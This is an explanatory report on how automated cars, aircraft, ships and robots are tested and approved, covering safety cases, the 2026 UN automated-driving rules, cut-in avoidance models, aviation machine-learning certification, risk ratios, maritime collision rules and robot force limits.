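| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | Steps for designing, verifying and validating an automated driving system (ADS) | Engineers trace "stop for pedestrians" to a braking requirement, and the track results back to it |

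*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) describes ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as insufficient for automation Levels 3 to 5, and uses UL 4600 and ISO 5083 to fill the gap. An assessor working through UL 4600's lists might notice that a shuttle company never considered wheelchair users. But UL 4600 sets no pass marks for driving, so the assessor can't use it to decide whether, say, two slow detections in 20,000 are too many.

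### Favourable evidence and unlike criteria

A safety case's main strength is combining different kinds of evidence. The pedestrian branch uses a detection rate, a proof and track measurements, which no leaderboard could combine into one sensible score. A safety case also makes assumptions visible, such as the dry track.

However, the company that wants approval usually writes the safety case, so it can choose favourable evidence. Suppose the shuttle's developer measures detection on five sets of recordings. One detection in 10,000 is too slow in four of them, but one in 200 is too slow in the fifth, which was recorded at dusk. If the safety case cites only the first four sets, every sentence in it could be accurate and the whole still badly misleading, and a reviewer who reads only that document would have no way to know about the fifth.

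The obvious remedy is to make the company list every test campaign, including abandoned ones, and give assessors access to the records. Setting the criteria before the results come in also helps. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) proposes a life cycle that builds the safety argument from the system's requirements, which should make it harder to invent an argument afterwards. Waymo's *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023) includes a procedure for assessing the credibility of the case itself.

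Making two companies' safety cases comparable is harder. Waymo groups its acceptance criteria for driving behaviour by, among other things, how severe a crash could be and what role its car plays in the conflict. Aurora starts with a master set of claims and adapts it to each vehicle and place of operation. Both approaches are reasonable, but a reader can't tell which vehicle is safer by comparing the two cases.

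Two companies could reach opposite decisions about the same vehicle. For example, human drivers might have 10 injury crashes over some distance, one of them with a cyclist, while a driverless fleet has 8 over the same distance, two of them with cyclists. A company that only requires fewer injury crashes in total would accept the fleet, but one that also requires that no group of road users be worse off would reject it. Both could describe their criterion as "no unreasonable risk". A regulator could prevent this by setting the top-level criteria itself and leaving companies to choose the evidence.

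### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. It voted separately on two matching texts because two treaties cover different groups of countries. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members accept one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement without mutual recognition, whose members include the United States, Canada and China. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that the vote was unanimous under the 1958 agreement and that 13 countries voted for the rules under the 1998 one.

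Both texts ask the manufacturer for the same main things:

- A safety management system, meaning audited company procedures that cover the ADS from development until after its release.
- Tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads.
- Evidence that the test environments are credible. A simulator's qualification under ISO/PAS 34506 could support this.
- A safety case showing that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk.
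- In-service monitoring, with reports to the authorities about safety-relevant occurrences.

Vehicles must also record safety-related data. Authorities can demand demonstrations, audits or further tests if the evidence doesn't convince them, according to Sidley's analysis of the January draft. The requirements for driving itself are qualitative, such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision".

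A general requirement like this needs a lot of interpretation. In May the group Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of other road users, and some experts asked whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), on a website that collects UN vehicle-rule documents, records that the experts postponed the decision. A fixed test could avoid the question by specifying, for example, a dummy dog 50 cm tall, but it would not cover smaller animals.

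### Why the drafters avoided fixed pass marks

In March, Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The range of vehicles is one likely reason. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026), Regulation No. 185 covers vehicles from small four-wheelers to buses and heavy lorries. Standing bus passengers need gentler braking than belted car passengers, so even a simple cut-in test would need several sets of numbers.

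The texts also have to work both in Europe, where an authority approves a vehicle type before sale, and in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. A safety case fits both legal systems because an authority can review it before sale or ask for it later. Representatives of the carmakers' association OICA praised the outcome for bridging the two systems.

Regulators also wanted to avoid favouring one technology. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir welcomed an approach that is neutral about technology and use. AAMVA (2026), the association of North American vehicle administrators, supported the draft's preference for performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones. A test designed around a list of detected objects, for instance, would be hard to apply to an end-to-end system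 that produces no such list.

These are decent reasons not to rely on a single test, but weaker reasons to omit numerical limits. The rules could set different limits for buses and cars, as the EU already does for cut-ins.

Delegates had noticed the gap years earlier. According to GlobalAutoRegs, while a UN group was developing the combined test method, China's expert asked how to ensure that the method's four kinds of assessment were sufficient together. Canada's co-chair referred him or her to a chapter on applying the method. OICA's expert asked whether one subgroup was meant to produce pass/fail criteria or just to share information. Under the new rules, each authority has to decide for itself whether a manufacturer has shown enough.

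Some details are still unfinished. A British paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) identifies requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no specific assessment provision, and assessment provisions that have no matching requirement. Japan has proposed discussing end-to-end systems, because their decisions are hard to inspect or reproduce and investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident. The working group that will deal with such questions meets in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its draft proposals.

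Common measures are also under discussion. In October the European Commission presented the group with results from 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes in a large set of recordings of ordinary drivers. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and time to collision (TTC) did so with a score of 0.832. A score of 0.883 means that the measure ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. These results are useful for choosing what to monitor, but telling a crash from normal driving is much easier than telling which of two careful fleets is safer.

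### When the rules take effect

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the text to the treaty's parties on 30 July, and the regulation will take effect six months later, around 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object. That would require objections from 13 of the 62 parties, which seems very unlikely after a unanimous vote. In June, the working party's secretary also gave journalists a January date, but UN News wrongly reported that the regulation would take effect in about a month.

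The regulation is also legally adopted only at the end of this period, although the UN and the press date its adoption to the June vote.

GTR No. 26 has no equivalent date because it doesn't bind manufacturers directly. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each member country is expected to start putting some or all of it into national law, and must explain in writing if it finds it can't. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations. Canada expects to update its vehicle standards in the coming years (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

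### Which cut-ins could a careful driver avoid?

The older UN Regulation No. 157 comes much closer to a common test. It covers automated lane keeping, in which a car drives itself on a motorway while the driver stays ready to take over. The original version applied only below 60 km/h and without lane changes, and later amendments extended it to 130 km/h. The car must avoid every cut-in collision that is preventable according to the regulation's models of a driver's response.

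The simplest rule assumes a reaction time of 0.35 s followed by braking at 6 m/s², as *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) describes. If the other car holds its speed, a collision is preventable when

$$\text{TTC} > \frac{v}{2 \times 6} + 0.35,$$

where $v$ is the closing speed in m/s and TTC is in seconds. At 10 m/s the threshold is 1.18 s, or a gap of 11.8 m.

The regulation also contains a model of a careful and competent human driver and a "fuzzy safety model". The fuzzy model computes two danger scores between 0 and 1 and brakes as soon as either rises above 0, so it can brake early and gently, as a defensive driver would. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives its main parameters: a reaction time of 0.75 s, comfortable braking of up to 4 m/s², maximum braking of 6 m/s², and a limit of 12.65 m/s³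 on how quickly braking can increase. At that limit, reaching full braking takes 0.47 s.

The table compares three sets of assumptions for a closing speed of 10 m/s. The last row replaces the full fuzzy model with a driver who has the same reaction time and brakes but responds only at the moment of the cut-in and then brakes as hard as possible.

| Assumptions | Delay | Time to reach 6 m/s² | Shortest avoidable gap | Verdict on a crash after a 15 m cut-in |
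|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rule, belted passengers | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | 10.8 m | Failure |
| Regulation No. 157, simple rule | 0.35 s | Immediate | 11.8 m | Failure |
| Driver with the fuzzy model's reaction and brakes | 0.75 s | 0.47 s | 18.1 m | Unavoidable |

After a 15 m cut-in, the driver in the last row hits the other car at a closing speed of about 6 m/s. An ADS that crashed in the same situation would fail under either of the first two rules, but a regulator who used this driver as the standard would excuse it. The disagreement also grows with speed. At a closing speed of 20 m/s, a crash is avoidable under the simple rule if the gap is above about 40 m, while the slower driver needs about 53 m to avoid one.

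Whether a crash counts as avoidable also depends on when the driver starts to respond. If the other car visibly drifts towards the lane 0.7 s before entering it, the gap at that moment is 22 m, and the slower driver can avoid the crash by responding then. A model with slow reactions but good anticipation can therefore be stricter than one with fast reactions but no anticipation.

Researchers can run the models themselves. *Improvement of Collision Avoidance in Cut-In Maneuvers Using Time-to-Collision Metrics* (2025) used a public repository that implements four of them, including Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, and added a fifth of its own. It describes the simple Regulation No. 157 rule as being of limited use at high speeds. The code and numbers are public, so two laboratories can at least agree on what each model would have done, which most safety cases don't allow.

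Regulation No. 185 has only part of this advantage. It requires an ADS to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but draft guidance from July lets manufacturers explain how they apply that requirement. They can use a reference driver, define good behaviour directly, or combine the two, and according to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the draft doesn't presume that any one approach is better. One manufacturer could therefore use the 0.35 s rule and another the slower driver. An authority might reject the easier standard, but the draft contains no instruction to do so. Publishing each manufacturer's reference model and parameters would be an easy improvement, because readers could then recalculate the verdicts.

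### Which rules prescribe concrete tests?

National and regional rules differ in how much they leave to the manufacturer.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Concrete driving tests |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | In force from about 30 January 2027 | Kinds of test, but no numerical pass marks |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | In force | Yes, with a numerical rule for cut-ins |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force | Yes, with numerical limits for some situations |
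| EU Regulation 2026/481, valet parking | In force since March 2026 | A list of scenarios, but the approval authority sets the pass marks |
| China's mandatory standard | In force from July 2027 | Simulation, track and road tests, with more detail than the GTR |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Law, with detailed rules left to secondary legislation | None in the Act |
| US federal rules | Manufacturers certify their own vehicles | For brakes and other equipment, but not for automated driving |

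The EU's 2022 regulation sets limits, such as the cut-in rule, and also requires documents showing that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk. The European Commission justified requiring these documents by citing the complexity of automated driving. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD. Companies can aim for this standard, but they still have to choose comparable human drivers, which crash statistics show is difficult.

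For automated valet parking, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds the most concrete scenarios of any of these rules. Testers place an object in locations such as behind a curve, in the middle of a parking space and within a metre of the start or end of a ramp. The car has to stop, then continue once they remove the object. In other tests, pedestrians cross the car's path or it has to give way to another car.

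The regulation also drops the usual allowance for unavoidable cut-ins, so a parking car must avoid every collision with anything that enters its path in the direction of travel. The regulation permits speeds up to 30 km/h, but a car with the delay and braking from the EU's cut-in rule can stop for a child who steps out from between parked cars 3 m ahead only if it is travelling at about 17 km/h or less. The manufacturer therefore has to make the car slow down wherever parked vehicles block the view.

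Even these tests don't produce comparable results. They use the "smallest relevant object", which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. The manufacturer specifies its size. One company might use a dummy 80 cm tall and another a dummy 110 cm tall, and both could pass, but only the first would have shown that its car stops for a toddler. The approval authority can ask for more scenarios and sets the pass marks, so it could insist on a smaller dummy, but authorities in two countries could decide this differently.

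China announced its standard on 4 August 2026. China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that it applies to Level 3 and Level 4 systems in passenger and goods vehicles, but not to automated parking. Manufacturers must test in simulation, on test grounds and on roads, and Level 3 vehicles must monitor whether the driver is ready to take over. The standard is more detailed than the draft GTR, which could make Chinese approvals easier to compare with one another, but not necessarily with European ones.

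Britain's Act requires the government to publish safety principles, which must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and to improve road safety in Britain overall. The Act leaves tests and thresholds to later rules and to the authorities that apply them. HORIBA MIRA argued for a safety case report because it would let companies use different assurance methods while giving the regulator a record to examine.

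American federal standards prescribe concrete tests for equipment such as brakes and mirrors, and manufacturers certify that their cars meet them. No federal standard covers how well an automated driving system drives. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) describes a review of how 81 of these standards apply to new designs, including automated vehicles. *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) reports that changes to the standards on gear selection and light-vehicle brakes were still only proposals in early July 2026.

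A more basic difference, according to that paper, is that European-style approval collects most of the evidence before sale, while the American system relies more on reports from vehicles already in use. The quality of crash reporting therefore matters especially in the United States. Sidley notes that federal law also requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective. A braking distance meets that requirement much more easily than a judgement about a safety case, which may be one reason why NHTSA is working on voluntary guidance instead. In July it asked for comments on possible chapters, including safety cases, work zones and verification methods. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027.

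Several other countries have chosen safety cases. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) lists them as compulsory in Japan and as part of a national system that Australia is still building. Singapore approves a safety case for each ODD but also requires scenario tests in simulation. Combining the two seems better than using either alone, because the tests set a common minimum for every vehicle in the same ODD, and the safety case is flexible enough to address dangers that the tests leave out.

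### Is approval an experiment on the public?

Regulators can't fully inspect how an ADS will behave on real roads, or verify it in a laboratory. According to *A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026), the EU's 2022 regulation therefore limits where the system may drive, judges the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead of the mechanisms inside it, and moves part of the assessment to public roads and to the period after sale. Eriksson makes the strongest criticism of this European approach, arguing that it removes the boundary between testing and deployment and makes the public the subjects of an open-ended experiment.

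The description is largely right. Approval under the EU rules doesn't establish how often a vehicle will crash, and the manufacturer has to keep collecting safety data afterwards. Pedestrians also have no chance to refuse, because they can't choose which cars they meet, unlike volunteers in a drug trial or passengers, who can choose an ordinary taxi.

A fixed test wouldn't remove the uncertainty, though, because a car that passed every compulsory scenario would still meet situations on public roads that the test didn't cover. The EU has capped registrations of each driverless vehicle type at 1,500 a year. Even if 1,500 robotaxis each drove 50,000 miles a year, they would need almost four years to cover Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles without a death, so the EU can't have such evidence before it grants an approval.

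The cap is also a partial answer to Eriksson, because it limits how many people a bad system can endanger. In March 2026 the EU lifted it only for valet parking, where cars drive slowly and additional scenarios apply. Regulators say they keep the rest flexible because the technology is still changing, and a rule that fixed today's tests could block a safer design or miss a new kind of failure. Richard Damm, who chairs the UN working party behind the new rules, said they are "not a compromise on safety". The FIA, the international motoring federation, was more cautious. Its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) describes the rules as a beginning, not definitive validation of the technology.

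If some of the assessment has to take place on public roads, regulators could at least decide in advance which results would lead them to restrict or suspend an approval, as in a good experiment, and publish both the criteria and the results. The reporting thresholds in the UN's draft guidance only determine when an authority is notified of an event, so someone still has to decide how many reports are too many.

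## How are autonomous aircraft, ships and robots evaluated?

None of these three domains has a shared benchmark for complete vehicles or machines. Aviation comes closest, with a common metric and published limits for one function, avoiding other aircraft.

| | Aircraft and drones | Ships | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety target | For large aeroplanes, about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours from any one cause | As safe as a conventional ship | Acceptable risk of injury, with force limits for contact |
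| Main test method | Tests traced to written requirements, plus simulated encounters | Simulated encounters, then sea trials | Task trials, with separate safety measurements |
| Nearest thing to a shared benchmark | Risk ratios for collision avoidance | The Imazu problems, a set of 22 encounters | Task-success benchmarks such as LIBERO |
| Main standard | ED-324/ARP6983 for machine learning, still a draft | MASS Code, voluntary since July 2026 | ISO 10218 for industrial robots, revised in 2025 |

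### Why tracing requirements to code fails for a neural network

Test flights cannot confirm that an aircraft meets aviation's safety target. By Kalra and Paddock's method, 95% confidence would take about 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure, or more than 3,400 years for a hundred aircraft flying day and night. Aviation authorities therefore rely on strict control of how engineers develop software. The standard DO-178C sets the level of control by the worst effect a software error could have, from level D for minor effects to level A for catastrophic ones.

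Suppose a system must warn the pilot when the aircraft is below 500 feet with its wheels up. A reviewer can trace that requirement to a line of code that checks the altitude and the wheels. Testers write tests from the requirements and record which lines of code they run. If a line never runs, a test or a requirement is missing, or the line shouldn't be there.

Requirements tracing and test coverage don't work well for neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that people can't interpret a network's numerical weights, so a reviewer can't link a requirement to the part that implements it. Coverage also becomes meaningless because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a runway-detection network could reach 100% coverage on a single photograph of an empty sky.

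Developers also train networks on powerful computers and then convert them to run on much smaller ones in the aircraft. They have to show that the conversion didn't change the network's behaviour, and Bezzecchi and colleagues note that developers can check this only after fitting the network into the larger system.

### What aviation authorities want instead

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants "learning assurance", which is evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model will work on new data. Developers must document where their data came from, test on independent data, and quantify how much worse the model could perform in service.

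Suppose a runway detector misses 50 of 10,000 independent test images. Its miss rate is 0.5%, and the true rate is below about 0.63% with 95% confidence, provided the images represent the conditions the detector will meet. Even with no misses, the test would show only that the rate is below about 0.03% per image. This falls far short of demonstrating one failure in a billion hours, which helps explain why EASA said it would at first accept machine learning only below levels A and B.

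EASA's guidance is still changing. Its latest final concept paper, from March 2024, covers AI that assists people or works with them under their oversight. EASA (2026) lists two newer documents, including detailed specifications it proposed in November 2025 to apply the EU's AI Act to aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* (2025) reports that a second proposal would fit these specifications into the rules for each part of aviation.

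The other is a third issue of the concept paper, which EASA opened for comment in June 2026. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and operations with no human present. Comments closed on 12 August, and in early December EASA still called the document a proposal.

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual products. Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, a level D function because the pilot makes the decision. The company described the network's operating conditions, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on what evidence would show compliance. This sets a precedent, but for an easy case, and Cofer works for Collins.

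SAE and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, have been working on a joint standard, ARP6983 / ED-324, since 2019. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's slide presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only supervised models that stop learning before deployment, at level C or below. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committee was then aiming for June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. A report on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

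Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA worries the draft focuses on the development process instead of the finished model. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for properties such as the model's expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in input, then show that the deployed system meets them. This seems a better basis for comparison, since two companies can follow the same process and produce models of very different quality. But each applicant would choose its own requirements, so the evidence wouldn't provide a shared benchmark.

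### A common metric for avoiding other aircraft

Engineers have long tested collision-avoidance systems on large numbers of simulated encounters. A near mid-air collision usually means that two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The risk ratio is

$$\text{RR} = \frac{P(\text{near collision with the system})}{P(\text{near collision without it})}.$$

If a million simulated encounters produce 2,000 near collisions without a collision avoidance system and 100 with it, the risk ratio is 0.05. Testers can also check how many of the 100 happened only because of the system's instruction to manoeuvre.

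MIT Lincoln Laboratory has published statistical models of how aircraft meet, based largely on radar recordings of American airspace, so developers don't have to supply their own encounters for testing. ASTM F3442, a standard for systems that help smaller drones avoid other aircraft, sets maximum risk ratios. ACAS Xu, the source of the best-known problems in neural-network verification, belongs to the family of systems that engineers evaluate this way. Road vehicles have no equivalent combination of public traffic model, common metric and pass mark.

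The metric covers only one function, and a model based on past traffic may not represent airspace with many delivery drones. Two laboratories can also get different ratios if they assume different sensor errors or pilot delays.

### The drone-testing competition

The workshop that runs the car-testing competition also runs one for drones. Khatiri, Saurabh and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *SBFT Tool Competition 2024 - CPS-UAV Test Case Generation Track* to encourage software-testing researchers to work on drones. Entrants write programs that place box-shaped obstacles along a set flight route, and the organisers score how close the drone comes to hitting them.

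All entrants test the same open-source software, PX4-Avoidance, which steers a drone around obstacles using its cameras. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) describes the rules. The obstacles can't overlap and must fit inside a 70 by 40 m area. A set of tests scores well if the drone passes close to obstacles and the tests differ from one another.

*Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025) presents one of the 2025 entries and states that a flight counts as dangerous if the drone comes within 1.5 m of an obstacle. A single simulated flight can take several minutes, so this entry first estimates the drone's path with a simpler simulator, which is about ten times faster. At three minutes per full simulation, for example, five hours allows 100 full simulations or about 1,000 quick ones. The quick simulator uses the same path planner as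 the full one, which should help, but it could still discard dangerous layouts, as simple car simulators did in SimFusion's tests.

The competition has run every year since 2024, and researchers also use it as a benchmark outside the contest. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, for example, evaluates a new method using the competition's routes and scoring. As in the car contest, the results rank test generators, not vehicles. The obstacles don't move, so the contest doesn't test whether a drone can avoid a bird or another drone.

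### How do testers score a ship's judgement?

In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS). The code covers remotely operated and autonomous cargo ships. It took effect on 1 July and is voluntary. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), these ships should meet the level of safety, security and environmental protection expected of a conventional ship. NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, which analyses an advanced draft, says the code applies even if there is a crew on board.

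The code is goal-based, so it resembles the UN's rules for cars more than a fixed test. A ship's master remains responsible for the ship, even when working from shore. The IMO plans to gather experience before it adopts a compulsory code by July 2030, which would take effect in January 2032. Gathering experience first is sensible because few crewless ships are operating yet.

Autonomous ships also have to follow the international collision regulations of 1972, which rely heavily on a sailor's judgement. The regulations require, for example, early action to avoid a collision and a change of course large enough for the other ship to notice, and testers have to turn such phrases into numbers.

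| What the rules ask for | A metric a tester could use | What the number leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Give way early | Time left before the closest approach when the ship starts to turn | Ten minutes may be early for a ferry and late for a tanker |
| Make a change of course that others will notice | At least 30° in one turn | A narrow channel may not have room |
| Turn to starboard when meeting head-on | The side on which the ships pass | How nearly opposite their courses must be |
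| Hold course and speed while the other ship gives way | Change in course and speed | How long to wait if the other ship does nothing |

The most common starting point is the closest point of approach. If $\mathbf{p}$ is the other ship's position relative to the ship under test and $\mathbf{w}$ its relative velocity, the time $t$ until the closest approach and the distance $d$ at that moment are

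$$t = -\frac{\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{w}}{|\mathbf{w}|^2}, \qquad d = |\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{w}\,t|.$$

Suppose the ship under test heads north at 5 m/s. Another ship is 3 km north and 3 km east of it, heading west at 4 m/s. If neither turns, they come closest after about 11 minutes, at a distance of 470 m, and the ship under test crosses 600 m ahead of the other.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what counts as a "risk of collision". If there is a risk, the ship under test has to give way, because the other ship is on its starboard side, and it should normally avoid crossing ahead. A tester who sees a risk only below 400 m would pass a ship that does nothing here, while one who uses 1 km would fail it. The 400 m threshold might suit a harbour, and the 1 km threshold the open sea.

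Two ships can also pass their own tests and still respond badly to each other. Suppose one developer programs its ship to give way five minutes before the closest approach. Another programs its ship to hold course, but to manoeuvre if the other ship hasn't turned with six minutes left. When they meet, the second ship manoeuvres a minute before the first does. A test in which the other ship follows a script would miss this, so testers should also run different companies' systems against each other.

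Many papers on ship collision avoidance use the same test scenarios, the Imazu problems, which are 22 encounters with one to three other ships. They specify the layout of the ships, but not a ship model, a safe distance or a way to score compliance with the rules. Woerner, Benjamin and colleagues proposed numerical scores for compliance in *Quantifying Protocol Evaluation for Autonomous Collision Avoidance* (2019). Combining such scores with the Imazu problems and a standard ship model would make a reasonable research benchmark, though experienced sailors would still need to agree on the thresholds.

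### Robots that finish the task and robots that don't hurt anyone

Robotics has many shared benchmarks, and most of them measure task success. LIBERO, for example, has 130 simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects, and its basic score is the share of attempts that succeed. NIST's warehouse competition also scores robots on the tasks they complete.

Safety evaluation covers what happens when a person gets in the way. ISO 10218 requires a hazard assessment for industrial robots. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification whose content went into the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, gives suggested limits for contact between a robot and different parts of the body. For a hand trapped against a surface, the limit is 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kg. An engineer can measure the force by having the robot press on an instrument.

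Suppose robot A packs 95 of 100 boxes correctly but presses on a trapped hand with 200 newtons, while robot B packs 80 and never presses with more than 100 newtons. Robot A scores higher on a benchmark that counts correctly packed boxes, but only robot B stays within the force limit. The benchmark may even penalise safe behaviour, because a robot that stops for a person can run out of time. However, a robot that never moves will pass a safety test. A benchmark could avoid both problems by counting only the tasks that a robot finishes while staying within the force limit.

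The force limit, like a safe following distance for cars, doesn't depend on how the controller works. But a robot with a learned controller may move differently each time, so a few measurements might miss its hardest push. Force limits also don't help if the robot is holding a knife.

Testers can evaluate mobile robots with methods developed for vehicles. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) describes how ANYbotics, which makes four-legged inspection robots, adopted a test generator that researchers had built for drones. The generator searches for obstacle layouts that make the robot fail.

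### What developers reported in 2019

Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues surveyed developers in several of these domains between April and June 2019 and published the results in 2025 as *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*. A total of 110 people qualified. Of those who named an industry, 40% worked on space systems, 16% in aviation, 13% in the military and 9% on cars.

Only 12% of the 58 autonomous components that respondents described used machine learning, while 35% used explicit rules. This is probably the most dated result. Several of the problems in this section arise mainly with learned components, so most of these developers had not yet faced them.

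In a survey, 56% of 32 respondents said they had specifically verified and validated the autonomous functions, 22% said they had not, and the rest said the question didn't apply. Simulation, ordinary software tests and manual reviews were about equally common, and automated analysis of models was the rarest method. Only 24% of 41 respondents said their system had gone through certification. The samples were small, and the researchers recruited people through their own contacts, mailing lists and conferences, so these percentages describe the respondents better than they describe any industry. The team is now repeating the survey.

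In 2018 the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advises the US government, published *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation of Autonomous Systems*, a review of the challenges that autonomy posed for defence testing. It appeared a year before SAE and EUROCAE formed their joint committee, and is now useful mainly for showing how long the military has known about these challenges.

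### Which methods could transfer to road vehicles?

The risk ratio is the most promising candidate, but it needs a baseline. For an aircraft, testers can compare the same encounter with the collision-avoidance system on and off. A driverless car with its driving system off doesn't drive, so testers would have to substitute a reference driver, such as one of the models in UN Regulation No. 157. They would also need a public model of road traffic that regulators accept. Road traffic is harder to model than aircraft encounters because it involves more participants, tighter spaces and customs that vary by place, so a model of Phoenix might be wrong for Mumbai.

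The same search-based approach to generating tests already works well for cars, drones and walking robots. Testers have to change the obstacles and the measure of danger, but not the basic search. Other industries could also adopt the FAA's list of model properties as a reporting format. If carmakers, for example, published the expected error and sensitivity of their pedestrian detectors, measured on the same data, buyers and regulators could at least compare the detectors.

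Numerical limits are harder to transfer between types of vehicle. A clearance of 1.5 m is normal for a car passing a parked van, but dangerously small for a drone in the competition or for a tanker.
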